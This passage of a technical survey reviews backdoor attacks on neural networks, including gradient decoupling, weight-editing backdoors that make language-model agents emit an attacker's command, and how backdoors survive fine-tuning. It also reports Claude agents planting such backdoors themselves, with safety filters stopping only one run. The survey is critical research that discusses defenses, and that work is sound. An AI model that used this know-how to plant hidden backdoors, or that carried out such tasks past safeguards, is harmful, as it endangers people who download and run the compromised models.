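*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) raises another doubt about PCGrad. With many tasks, the rule works well only if it makes its corrections in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always right. This objection is weaker for a simple backdoor, because with only two tasks there is no order to choose.

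### An attacker who can't see the training

MGDA sets the loss weights automatically, which is most useful to an attacker who can't experiment. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, studied an attacker who has compromised only the code that computes the loss. This attacker can't change the stored training data, watch the code run or obtain the finished model. During training, the malicious code makes poisoned copies of the victim's examples and adds a backdoor loss. The attacker doesn't know in advance how large that loss will be compared with the victim's, so the code uses MGDA to balance them.

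The attack planted backdoors in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The triggers could be as small as a single pixel. Some versions made a model switch to a different task that violates privacy. Others made it respond to a feature that already occurs in ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the inputs.

With fixed loss weights, a blind attacker would have to guess the right balance. An attacker who runs the whole training process could try several weights, test each model and keep the best one. MGDA would save that attacker time, but in this attack it mainly makes up for the blind attacker's lack of access.

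### Backdoors designed for later removal

PCGrad's best-documented use in a backdoor attack involves even less access. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao et al., 2025) describes a "revocable backdoor", in which the attacker contributes some correctly labelled training images and later asks the model's owner to delete some of them. Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR have led developers to create "unlearning" methods, which reduce the influence of particular examples without retraining the model from scratch. The attacker exploits such a method to erase the backdoor after using it.

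The conflict in this attack is between two aims for the trigger, rather than between the backdoor and the clean task. The trigger must work before the deletion and stop working after it, but a trigger that the model learns strongly is harder to erase. The attacker simulates both training and deletion on their own substitute model, and uses PCGrad to reconcile the gradients of the two aims in the network that generates the trigger. The victim's training program never uses PCGrad, so an attacker who controls only data can still combine gradients, just as ATAAT's data-only attacker calculates gradients on a public encoder.

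The table shows CIFAR-10 results for two unlearning methods. In each row, Song and colleagues designed the trigger using the same unlearning method that the model's owner later applied.

| Unlearning method | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 98.4% | 25.1% | 94.3% | 90.1% |
| UnrollSGD | 97.3% | 0.1% | 94.2% | 83.3% |

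UnrollSGD nearly removed the backdoor, but it also lowered the model's clean accuracy by 11 points, which the owner would probably notice. The first-order method reduced accuracy less, but the trigger still worked a quarter of the time. The success rate of COMBAT, an existing attack not designed for removal, fell from 98.5% to 46.0% with the first-order method and to 17.6% with UnrollSGD. Much of the erasure therefore comes from the unlearning itself.

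Song and colleagues also measured the cosine between the gradients of the two aims. It stayed around −0.65 without correction and around −0.35 when they used PCGrad and kept the same poisoned images throughout the design. They take this as evidence that the aims had become less opposed. However, their version of PCGrad removes only part of the conflicting component, and applying it to two gradients with a cosine of −0.65 gives about −0.32. If they measured the cosine after the correction, the increase may come only from the correction itself.

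Their ablation doesn't isolate PCGrad either. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 before and after first-order unlearning.

| Version | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98.4% | 25.1% |
| No PCGrad and no fixed images | 98.6% | 68.6% |
| No loss for the removal aim | 97.5% | 32.5% |

Removing both corrections left the attack unchanged but made the backdoor much harder to erase. The last row suggests that the fixed images account for most of this difference. That run had no loss for the removal aim, so PCGrad had no second gradient to reconcile, yet attack success still fell to 32.5%, not far from the full method's 25.1%. This assumes that the run kept the fixed images, as removing one part at a time would imply. A run with the fixed images and the removal loss but without PCGrad would show how much the gradient correction contributes.

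## What does access to a finished model's weights allow?

An attacker who can change a finished model's weights can add a backdoor without having the victim's training data or repeating the original training. One approach, parameter isolation, trains the backdoor using only weights that the clean task hardly uses. This does not guarantee orthogonal gradients or always preserve the model's normal abilities, although Chen and colleagues say that it does both. The robot model they attacked this way did worse at its normal tasks than an unpoisoned one.

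The attacker can also skip training and edit a few weights directly. In November 2026, researchers showed that such edits can plant reliable backdoors in language and vision-language models with little measured harm to normal performance.

### Confining the backdoor to quiet neurons

Parameter isolation starts from a model that already does its clean task. The attacker runs ordinary inputs through it and looks for dormant neurons, which are almost inactive on those inputs. A mask then sets which weights can change. Its entry is 1 for each weight that belongs to a dormant neuron and 0 for every other weight. A training step on poisoned examples becomes

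$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\,(M \odot g_{\text{backdoor}})$$

where $M$ is the mask and $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. A weight with a 0 in the mask stays exactly as it was. Neurotoxin restricts the attacker's updates in a similar way, but it works while other participants are still training the model. In Chen and colleagues' method, the clean training is over and this phase uses only poisoned examples.

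The idea comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another and a mask protects the earlier tasks from being forgotten. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, trained an image network on one task, removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest to recover the lost accuracy. They then froze the remaining weights and trained the removed ones on the next task. Removing 75% of the weights raised the network's error on the first task from 28.4% to 30.9%, and adding three more tasks raised it no further. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, let the network learn masks for whole neurons, and reduced forgetting by 45% to 80% compared with earlier methods.

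Both methods require the user to tell the network which task it is doing, so that the network can turn off whatever was added for later tasks. A backdoored model has no such switch. Mallya and Lazebnik note that their network can't do all of its tasks at once, because the added weights change how its filters respond.

The rule used by Serrà and colleagues also depends on the switch. It fully freezes a weight only if earlier tasks used the neurons at both ends. A weight from a new neuron to an old one can still change, which is harmless only because the network turns off the new neuron during the old task. In a backdoored model, the new weights are always on, and the model has to recognise the trigger from the input itself.

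A network that uses masks of this kind can also run out of free weights after many tasks. *AdaHAT*, a later version of Serrà and colleagues' method, therefore allows small changes to protected weights. An attacker who plants a single backdoor is unlikely to run out of free weights.

### Does the mask guarantee orthogonal gradients?

Chen and colleagues argue that the mask strictly guarantees orthogonality because the two tasks use separate weights. But the mask changes only the backdoor gradient. The clean loss can still have a gradient on the weights that the attacker trains, so the dot product is

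$$(M \odot g_{\text{backdoor}}) \cdot g_{\text{clean}} = \sum_{i:\,M_i = 1} g_{\text{backdoor},i}\; g_{\text{clean},i}$$

The sum covers only the weights the attacker can change, so it is guaranteed to be zero only if the clean gradient is zero on all of them.

Suppose a model has two weights and the attacker can change only the second. The mask zeroes the first entry of the backdoor gradient, turning (−0.4, 0.92) into (0, 0.92). If the clean gradient is (1, 0), it is orthogonal to the masked gradient. If the clean gradient is (1, −0.3), its cosine with the masked gradient is −0.29, so the attacker's step still raises the clean loss.

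Whether a weight's gradient is zero on clean inputs depends on whether the weight enters or leaves the neuron. For a weight leaving the neuron, the gradient is the neuron's output multiplied by the error at the next neuron, so it is zero on every clean input if the neuron outputs zero on all of them.

The gradient for a weight entering the neuron is the product of the input that the weight carries, the slope of the neuron's response, and the error that comes back through the neuron's outgoing weights. The neuron's output isn't a factor, so a neuron that outputs zero can still have a nonzero gradient. For the gradient to be zero whatever the input, either the slope or the returning error must be zero. A ReLU neuron that is firmly off has zero slope because its output stays at zero when its total input changes slightly.

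Many language models, including the one inside OpenVLA, use gated neurons instead, which can be silent for two different reasons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) write the output of such a neuron as

$$a = \text{silu}(w_g \cdot h)\,(w_u \cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the neuron's input and $w_g$ and $w_u$ are two sets of incoming weights. The function silu acts as a soft gate. It is close to zero for strongly negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones. The output can therefore be zero because the gate is shut, or because the second score, $w_u \cdot h$, is zero while the gate is open. The table shows the clean gradients in each case, with the input and the returning error both set to 1.

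| Neuron on a clean input | Output | Gradient, outgoing weight | Gradient, $w_g$ | Gradient, $w_u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate shut (scores −6 and 1) | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.012 | −0.015 |
| Gate open (scores 2 and 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |

The second neuron is completely inactive, yet the clean loss is very sensitive to one of its incoming weights. Chen and colleagues classify a neuron as dormant if its average activation is low, so their test would pick the second neuron before the first. An average can also hide rare but important activity. A neuron that outputs 5 on one clean input in 10,000 and zero on the rest has an average activation of only 0.0005.

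Zeng and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a group of neurons is dormant if silencing it barely changes the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. Choosing neurons by this measured effect disturbed the predictions much less than choosing them by the size of their contributions. But the second neuron in the table would still count as dormant, because silencing a neuron that outputs zero changes nothing.

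If a ReLU neuron is off on both clean and triggered inputs, the backdoor gradient on its weights is also zero, and training can't change them. The attacker therefore needs neurons that are off on clean inputs but at least slightly active on triggered ones, which can be difficult because the two kinds of input may be almost identical.

### Why clean behaviour can change anyway

Even if the clean gradient is initially zero on every weight the attacker trains, it may not remain zero, because inactive neurons may become active as their weights change.

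A ReLU neuron with incoming weights (−0.2, 1) has a score of −0.2 on a clean input of (1, 0), so it is off and all its clean gradients are zero. Adding the trigger changes the input to (1, 0.5), which raises the score to 0.3 and turns the neuron on. If the attacker trains for a stronger response to the trigger, a training step moves the incoming weights in the direction of the triggered input, for example by 0.3 × (1, 0.5), to (0.1, 1.15). The score on the triggered input rises to 0.675, but the score on the clean input also rises, to 0.1, so the neuron now fires on the clean input too. The step changed the clean output even though it was exactly orthogonal to the clean gradient, which was zero.

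Freezing the other weights doesn't prevent this, because they now receive a signal that was absent when the model learned its clean task. PackNet would switch that signal off.

LoRA adds a further difficulty because its adapters don't divide neatly between neurons. For the weights entering a layer, one of the adapter's two thin matrices has a separate row for each neuron, but all the neurons share the other. Changing the shared matrix can affect every neuron in the layer, including the busy ones. Chen and colleagues used LoRA but don't explain how they applied a neuron-based mask to the shared matrix.

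### How well isolation worked on OpenVLA

Chen and colleagues classified about 1.8% of OpenVLA's tunable parameters as dormant, excluding the frozen image encoder. The share rose from 0.5% in the language model's early layers to 3.2% in its last layers.

The triggers were meant to be concepts, such as an open drawer or a person wearing a watch, rather than fixed patterns. The table compares the method, which the paper calls explicit, with two baselines that also had access to the weights. Each cell lists the clean success rate followed by the targeted attack success rate.

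| Attack | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, by fine-tuning | 9.1 / 6.4 | 8.8 / 5.9 |
| Adapted BadVLA | 52.1 / 39.2 | 50.8 / 37.7 |
| ATAAT, explicit method | 78.1 / 72.5 | 79.3 / 74.8 |

ATAAT did much better than either baseline. On the Spatial suite, however, the model with the isolated backdoor had a success rate 13 percentage points below the unpoisoned model's 91.5%. Unless the attack started from a much weaker copy of the model, the backdoor damaged its normal performance, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim that existing abilities are "perfectly preserved" because the mask freezes the weights behind them. Newly active neurons, as in the ReLU example, or changes to shared adapter weights could have caused the damage, but Chen and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

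The explicit method also did worse than ATAAT's data-only method, by about 11 percentage points on every measure in both suites, even though it requires far more access. The comparison isn't exact, because the data-only attack used a physical object as its main trigger, and a concept may be harder to learn than an object. Still, the comparison gives an attacker with access to the weights no clear reason to prefer isolation. Chen and colleagues also expect isolation to help the backdoor survive later training.

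A smaller test makes the results harder to interpret. With no trigger present, the model with the isolated backdoor picked up a black bowl as instructed 95.3% of the time, and its trigger worked in 94.5% of the attack trials. The BadVLA baseline did almost as well, with 95.1% and 93.2%, although the paper says elsewhere that gradient conflict makes this attack collapse. In the attack trials, the robot was instructed to pick up a red cup, which was present. The paper doesn't say what the attacker wanted the robot to do instead, so in some of the trials counted as successes, it may have just followed the instruction.

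The experiments lack a control that uses a mask of the same size over randomly chosen weights. If a random mask worked equally well, the benefit would come from changing few weights rather than from choosing dormant ones. SDBA's backdoor in GPT-2 lasted longest when the attacker didn't avoid busy weights, which gives some reason to suspect this. Measuring the clean gradient on the trainable weights would also help, since the paper plots only one cosine curve for ATAAT and attributes it to both of ATAAT's methods.

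### Lazarus and direct edits to language models

An attacker who edits weights directly doesn't need a backdoor gradient, so there may be no gradients to decouple. The edit may still interfere with the model's output on clean inputs, so the attacker has to consider where to make the edit and whether it stays inactive until the trigger appears.

Microsoft's demonstration, called Lazarus, targets language model agents that can run commands on a computer. Zeng and colleagues repurposed fewer than ten dormant neurons to stay nearly inactive until the trigger appears, then push the model towards writing the attacker's command. The trigger can be in the user's request or in text the agent reads while working. Even a short command can cause serious harm, because it can download and run a longer program with all of the agent's permissions.

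In an 8-billion-parameter model, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer made the model predict the full command in 99.7% of triggered test cases. The command never appeared in the clean test cases. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate was 83.7%.

Zeng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such an edit needs to change clean behaviour. Let $\kappa$ be the average change in the model's next-token probabilities when the chosen neurons are silenced, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. On the clean inputs that the proof covers, they show that a suitable edit can keep the average difference between the original and edited models within

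$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon$$

Here the difference is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. The first term accounts for the loss of the neurons' original function. The second, $\varepsilon$, accounts for the effect of their new function on clean inputs, and in theory the attacker can make it as small as they like. If $\kappa$ is 0.001, the first term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

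This guarantee concerns the model's outputs after the edit, whereas Chen and colleagues' guarantee concerns its gradients before the edit. It assumes that a straight boundary inside the model can separate triggered inputs from clean ones, which is plausible because Zeng and colleagues found that simple classifiers could often separate them. It does not apply to clean inputs outside the covered set.

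Choosing dormant neurons was not enough to protect clean behaviour. Zeng and colleagues first calculated the edits directly, without gradient steps. In the 8-billion-parameter model, with a trigger that appeared during the agent's work, these edits produced a KL divergence of 2.8 on clean inputs, which means roughly that the tokens the original model would have written became 17 times less likely. The edited neurons still responded faintly to clean inputs, and their large outgoing weights amplified the response. A short period of gradient training on the edited weights alone, with a penalty for changing clean predictions, reduced the divergence to 0.002. The best version of Lazarus therefore uses gradients, and its objective explicitly balances the backdoor against clean behaviour.

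The refined edits had small effects on Qwen3.6-27B's benchmark scores. AIME is a mathematics competition, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line.

| Version of the model | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Trigger in the user's request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Trigger in text met while working | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

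The drop on Terminal-Bench is four of 88 tasks, each attempted once, so it could be chance. Even if the drop is real, someone who downloaded one of these models would probably not notice it.

For most of their attack figures, Zeng and colleagues measured whether the model predicted each token of the command in recorded sessions, with the earlier tokens already supplied. This is easier than making a live agent write and run the whole command. The command must also be in a format that the victim's agent software accepts. When one edit was tested with three agent programs, its success rates were 26% and 75% with the two whose formats it had been fitted to, and 40% with the third, which it had not been fitted to.

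### AI agents that plant the backdoor themselves

According to Zeng and colleagues, an AI coding agent discovered the main idea behind Lazarus. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude agents the whole task of planting backdoors in five vision-language models. The agents had to edit the models' weights without gradients or training, and design a trigger too faint for people to notice. Three of the models check images for unsafe content, and the other two read text in images.

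The triggers worked 93% to 100% of the time on the content checkers and 78% to 100% on the text readers. Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each successful run edited less than 0.03% of the model's weights and cost less than $30. The developer's safety filters stopped only one run. The 78% figure understates the harm, because the failed attacks still produced a garbled version of the attacker's text instead of the right answer.

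The agents often reused inactive or weakly active neurons to avoid disturbing clean behaviour, but another approach also worked. In one content checker, an agent edited the image encoder so that it encoded any picture with the trigger as if it were a blank grey image, which the rest of the model then rated safe. BadVLA also puts its backdoor in the perception module, but needs training to do so.

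Dabholkar and colleagues found that the clean behaviour of the edited models was fragile under quantization, which many users apply to compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. The original models still worked after compression, but only one of the six edited models tested kept both its backdoor and its normal behaviour at both levels of compression. After compression, two edited versions of one content checker agreed with the original on at most 5% of clean inputs. The edits seem to have depended on a fine numerical balance, which ordinary benchmark scores at full precision didn't show.

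Other results on how well AI systems can edit weights are mixed. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) reports that a general-purpose model planted backdoors in language models with a 99.2% success rate, at $1.74 per run. General abilities stayed within 1.7 points of the original. But Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, found that leading agents "cannot yet patch language models" reliably enough to do well on their 42 editing and analysis tasks. Planting a backdoor may be easier than making a repair because a backdoor needs only one fixed response. In *TrojanMaxxing*, the agent could also choose a trigger that the model would detect easily.

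### What this means for downloaded models

People often download compressed, fine-tuned or merged versions of a model that were uploaded by someone other than its original developer. Any of these uploaders could have edited the weights, so a model's good benchmark scores and its developer's reputation don't show that a particular copy is safe.

Microsoft advises comparing each copy with its stated base model. Pogorelec reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas an implanted backdoor tends to make large changes to a small number of weight vectors. This comparison requires a trustworthy original. A digital signature can show who released a model and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the model was safe when it was signed. Defenders can also prune dormant neurons, monitor the model's internal activity or have AI agents audit the weights.

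Zeng and colleagues also recommend limiting what an agent can do, by keeping passwords and important systems out of its reach and requiring approval before it runs consequential commands. These limits reduce the harm even if no one finds the backdoor.

Neither Lazarus nor *TrojanMaxxing* tested a robot model. FlipVLA, the bit-changing attack described earlier, made a finished robot model fail its tasks. Making it carry out a chosen task is probably harder, because a robot has to keep adjusting its movements to what its camera shows, while a language agent can do great damage with one short, fixed command.

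## Does a separated backdoor survive later training?

Developers often train a downloaded model further on their own clean data. A backdoor can survive this, but orthogonal gradients alone don't protect it. Some evidence suggests that aligned gradients protect it better, but this isn't settled.

If backdoor gradients are orthogonal to clean gradients, clean updates should leave the backdoor intact. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' theorem on image classifiers rests on this idea, as does the parameter isolation that Chen and colleagues proposed. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) instead proposes aligning the two, so that clean updates reinforce the backdoor. Its attack, P-Trojan, chooses a trigger whose gradients point in similar directions to the clean ones. The paper argues that the backdoor loss will then stay low as long as fine-tuning keeps the clean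 loss low.

Both can be right under the first-order rule. A training step on clean data leaves the backdoor loss unchanged if the clean and backdoor gradients are orthogonal, and lowers it if they are aligned. But the rule describes one small step, and a developer's training run may take thousands.

### Coding agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested whether backdoors in language-model coding agents survive later training. A comment in the code triggers the backdoor, which makes the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The attacker supplies the model and knows what kind of work it will do, but never sees the developer's training data.

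Zhan and colleagues compared an ordinary backdoor with PersistBD, which trains the backdoored model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and align it with clean training. The developer then fine-tunes the model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of agents solving software problems, and runs 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for fixing software issues. The ordinary backdoors worked every time before this training.

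| Model size | Backdoor | Attack success after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the drop in backdoor success, and reinforcement learning had almost no effect. Each figure comes from 100 triggered inputs, so changes of one or two points are not meaningful. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible in the agent's work, PersistBD's success on the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 34% to 42% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear whether such increases are reproducible.

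A careful developer would probably have noticed that something was wrong with the largest model, because planting the ordinary backdoor cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### Is alignment responsible?

PersistBD changes both the alignment between the clean and backdoor gradients and the strength of the backdoor, so the higher survival rates could come mostly from a stronger backdoor. Zhan and colleagues measure alignment by how much of the clean gradient lies along the backdoor gradient, which they call compatibility. PersistBD raised compatibility from −0.079 to +0.016 in the 7-billion-parameter model and from −0.121 to +0.001, which is practically orthogonal, in the 3-billion-parameter model. The backdoor loss also fell about 30-fold in the 7-billion-parameter model and more than 400-fold in the largest model.

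Zhan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of backdoor strength and gradient compatibility by making many variants of one model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, meaning near-orthogonal gradients, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, attack success generally rose with compatibility, though not steadily. This is the best evidence in the paper that compatibility helps backdoors survive, but the researchers caution that they could hold each factor only roughly constant.

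Slight alignment did not make up for a weak backdoor. Removing the part of PersistBD that strengthens the backdoor left compatibility positive, at +0.006, but the trigger worked only 5% of the time after fine-tuning. The ordinary backdoor's trigger worked 20% of the time, despite a compatibility of −0.079.

They also compared PersistBD with P-Trojan on the 7-billion-parameter model, in an earlier experiment where some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's. After fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor worked 40% of the time, P-Trojan 52%, PersistBD 80% and the two methods combined 100%. P-Trojan's gain is consistent with the alignment argument, but it could also come from P-Trojan's different trigger, which might be easier to learn.

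The first-order rule also got the direction of change wrong over the full training run. When the attacker released the 7-billion-parameter PersistBD model, its backdoor loss was below one millionth and its compatibility was positive, so a clean step should have lowered the loss further. After 3,000 steps, the trigger failed on 26% of test inputs. The researchers measured compatibility on the attacker's clean data, and the developer's data may have pulled the weights in other directions. The compatibility may also have disappeared as the weights moved.

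### BadCLIP++ and its proof

The highest survival rates are for backdoors in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) altered 1,500 of 500,000 image-text pairs so that the model would match any image containing the trigger with "banana". Their attack also moves the features of triggered images closer to each other and to those of real banana images. When the attacker controls training, the attack adds further objectives to keep the backdoor stable.

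They then applied four kinds of fine-tuning meant to remove backdoors. One was plain fine-tuning on clean data. The other three (CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and TSC) add objectives designed to break the link between the trigger and its target. The table gives attack success rates, including those for BadCLIP, an earlier version of the attack.

| Attack | Before | Plain fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP | TSC |
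|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.0% | 64.5% | 17.1% | 38.8% | 93.9% |
| BadCLIP | 98.8% | 92.5% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 96.6% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 96.3% | 99.99% |

Even BadNets, which is not designed to persist, worked nearly two-thirds of the time after plain fine-tuning. BadCLIP survived three of the methods but not CleanerCLIP, so surviving one kind of clean training does not reliably predict surviving another.

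BadCLIP++ was less persistent when the developer froze CLIP's image encoder and trained a new classifier on its features. Attack success was 87.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on CIFAR-10. Clean training can't have overwritten anything in the frozen encoder, so the new classifier must have assigned many of the triggered images to other classes.

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that clean and backdoor gradients are "co-directional", but they prove only that the dot product of the two is at least zero, so the gradients could be orthogonal. The proof assumes that the average features of triggered images are close to those of the target class, relative to the gap between that class and the others. It also assumes that changes to the weights can move the features in every direction, and that they are not far more effective in some directions than in others.

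They then bound the change in backdoor loss after one clean step:

$$\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \le -\eta\,(g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|^2$$

The first term is the first-order rule. The second accounts for curvature, where $\kappa$ is the largest curvature of the backdoor loss along the step. The model must also stay in a region where triggered images and their texts remain closely matched and the curvature is limited.

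If the dot product is positive, a small enough step makes the right-hand side negative, so the backdoor loss can't rise. If the dot product is zero, as it is for an orthogonal backdoor, only the curvature term remains, and it is positive for any step size, so the bound no longer rules out forgetting. Even for an aligned backdoor, the guarantee covers only one small step. The permitted step shrinks as the backdoor gradient gets shorter, which normally happens as the model learns the backdoor better.

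The survival rates in the table were measured over whole training runs and don't depend on the proof. But they don't show that alignment causes the survival, because the attack combines several methods. One of them discourages changes to weights that matter for the clean task, which is closer to parameter isolation than to alignment.

### Robot models after learning new tasks

The evidence on robots comes from *BadVLA*, whose backdoor makes a robot fail whenever the trigger is in view. The researchers planted it in a version of OpenVLA trained on one LIBERO suite, then fine-tuned the model on the other three. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't do any of the new tasks. Afterwards, the average attack success rate ranged from 90.6% to 97.9%, depending on the original suite.

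Those averages include the original suite, where the score didn't change. The averages for the new suites alone range from 87.5% to 97.7%. The lowest single score was 71.2%, for a model that went from the long tasks to the Goal suite. The paper's formula also lowers the score when clean performance drops, and that explains this result without any forgetting of the backdoor. The model had 71.2% of the unpoisoned model's clean success rate, so it could score 71.2% only by failing every task with the trigger present. The other scores fit the same pattern, although the formula's cap at 100% could hide a few successes with the trigger present.

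This backdoor may be unusually easy to preserve. It only has to make the robot fail, not produce a particular movement, and clean demonstrations don't train the robot to act on triggered features. Its survival also depends heavily on whether the perception module, which contains the backdoor, stayed frozen during the new training.

Chen and colleagues argue that ATAAT's isolated backdoors would also persist, because clean fine-tuning mainly updates active neurons and would barely change the dormant ones. They report no measurements of this. A new task could activate neurons that the old tasks left dormant. Neurotoxin, which relied on a similar idea, gave no clear benefit in GPT-2.

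### Why the starting angle matters less over time

In a model with two weights, the starting angle can quickly become irrelevant. Suppose there are two triggered examples, and the model's error equals the first weight on one and the second weight on the other. The backdoor loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Each step of clean training raises the first weight by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged.

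| Starting weights | Cosine at the start | Backdoor loss at the start | After 1 clean step | After 10 clean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0), conflict | −1 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.605 |
| (0, 0.1), orthogonal | 0 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| (−0.1, 0), aligned | +1 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.405 |

After one step, the aligned backdoor had improved and the other two had got worse. After ten steps, all three losses were at least 80 times their starting values. Perfect alignment delayed the damage by only two steps, because the weights soon passed the point that was best for the backdoor and the gradients began to conflict.

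In the orthogonal row, the gradients start out orthogonal only because the error on the first example is zero. A well-learned backdoor has tiny errors on nearly all triggered inputs, so its gradient is very small and its dot product with the clean gradient is close to zero, whether or not clean training will eventually damage the backdoor.

What matters over a long run is how far the weights move in directions that affect the backdoor. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, start from this idea. Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of an old skill when a network learns a new one. They measure it by the change in the model's outputs on the old task:

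$$\text{forgetting} = \|\nabla_\theta f_0(X)\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})\|^2$$

Here $X$ is the old task's data and $\nabla_\theta f_0(X)$ contains the gradients of the model's outputs on that data. The formula uses the total change in the weights, not the direction of the first step. In the two-weight model, ten clean steps change the first weight by 1, so forgetting is 1 in all three rows, whatever the starting angle.

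This also helps explain why the backdoor's strength mattered so much in the coding agents. A trigger works as long as the attacker's command remains the model's most likely output, so a stronger backdoor can withstand more change. A flatter backdoor loss would also help. If the error on the first example were only 0.3 times the first weight, ten clean steps would raise the orthogonal backdoor's loss to 0.05 instead of 0.505.

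The formula relies on the same straight-line assumption as the orthogonality theorem, so in real networks even the total change in the weights doesn't fully determine what the model forgets.

### What clean fine-tuning tells a defender

Zhu and colleagues consider a backdoor completely removed when the model gives the same outputs as a never-poisoned model on both clean and triggered inputs. Under their assumptions, this requires training that directly reverses the weight changes that created the backdoor while staying orthogonal to the clean task. Ordinary clean fine-tuning has no objective that pushes the weights in that direction. Their derivation assumes that the backdoor and clean tasks are orthogonal, which they acknowledge is not always true, so this condition is better treated as a guide than as a strict requirement.

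They also found that a backdoor can remain after it seems to have been removed. They applied several removal methods to image classifiers with ten different backdoors, then briefly fine-tuned the models on data that included a few poisoned examples. Models that had never had a backdoor were highly resistant to this fine-tuning, so a rapid return suggests that traces of the old backdoor remained. SAU and PAM are existing removal methods, and BI-BAU is the researchers' own. The last row is an idealised case in which the defender has real triggered examples.

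| Method | Attack success after removal | After brief retraining with some poison | Clean accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAU | 10.8% | 77.7% | 84.4% |
| PAM | 12.9% | 45.2% | 83.1% |
| BI-BAU | 3.9% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| Unlearning with real triggers | 0.4% | 10.0% | 87.4% |

The attacks originally succeeded 97.0% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 90.3%. An attacker may be able to bring a backdoor back without retraining the model. Querying the SAU models and adjusting the inputs raised attack success to 45.7%. These defenses are all designed to remove backdoors, so it would be surprising if ordinary clean fine-tuning did better.

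More training on the same data may not help much either. Zhan and colleagues continued fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary backdoor for another 3,100 updates, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. A further 800 updates on the same data left it at 16%. When they switched to new clean data, attack success fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new data consisted of failed attempts at tasks, and the runs had different lengths, so the comparison doesn't prove that novelty made the difference. It also doesn't show that the model stayed good at its normal work.

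The researchers could track these declines because they knew the trigger. A developer who doesn't know it can't measure how often the attack succeeds, and good results on clean tasks after fine-tuning don't indicate whether the backdoor still works. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. A trigger that works 7% of the time, as in the fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model, has about a 52% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts.

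## Does the attacker's access determine the strategy?

An attacker's access limits which decoupling strategies they can use, and more access usually means more options. But no one has shown that each level of access has a best strategy. The few direct comparisons suggest that the choice also depends on what the attacker wants the backdoor to do and what will happen to the model later.

### What the mapping claims

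According to Chen and colleagues, an attacker who can only poison the training data uses implicit decoupling, and one who can change the model's weights uses parameter isolation. Their conclusion lists three strategies, "explicit decoupling, implicit decoupling, or representation anchoring", but representation anchoring seems to be another name for parameter isolation, because an appendix uses it for the same method. Huang, Chen and colleagues also describe ATAAT as having two strategies.

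Chen and colleagues write that ATAAT "intelligently selects the optimal gradient decoupling strategy" for the attacker's abilities, but the paper contains no selection procedure. They paired each of their two strategies with one access level in advance and tested it only at that level, so they have no comparison showing that either choice is optimal.

The broad category of attackers with access to weights includes companies that train models for clients, malicious insiders and people who upload altered LoRA adapters. A company that trains the model can shape it from the start, but an insider may have access only to the finished weights.

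The table below lists these cases separately and adds federated learning. There, a malicious participant can use any of the strategies on their own copy of the model, but the server's averaging dilutes the result.

| Access | What the attacker can see and change | Strategies this permits | Best evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some training data | Their own examples, plus any public model they use as a stand-in | Ordinary poisoning, implicit decoupling | ATAAT's perturbed images: 83.5% targeted success on Spatial | Whether the perturbation beats a well-designed plain trigger with the same model and target |
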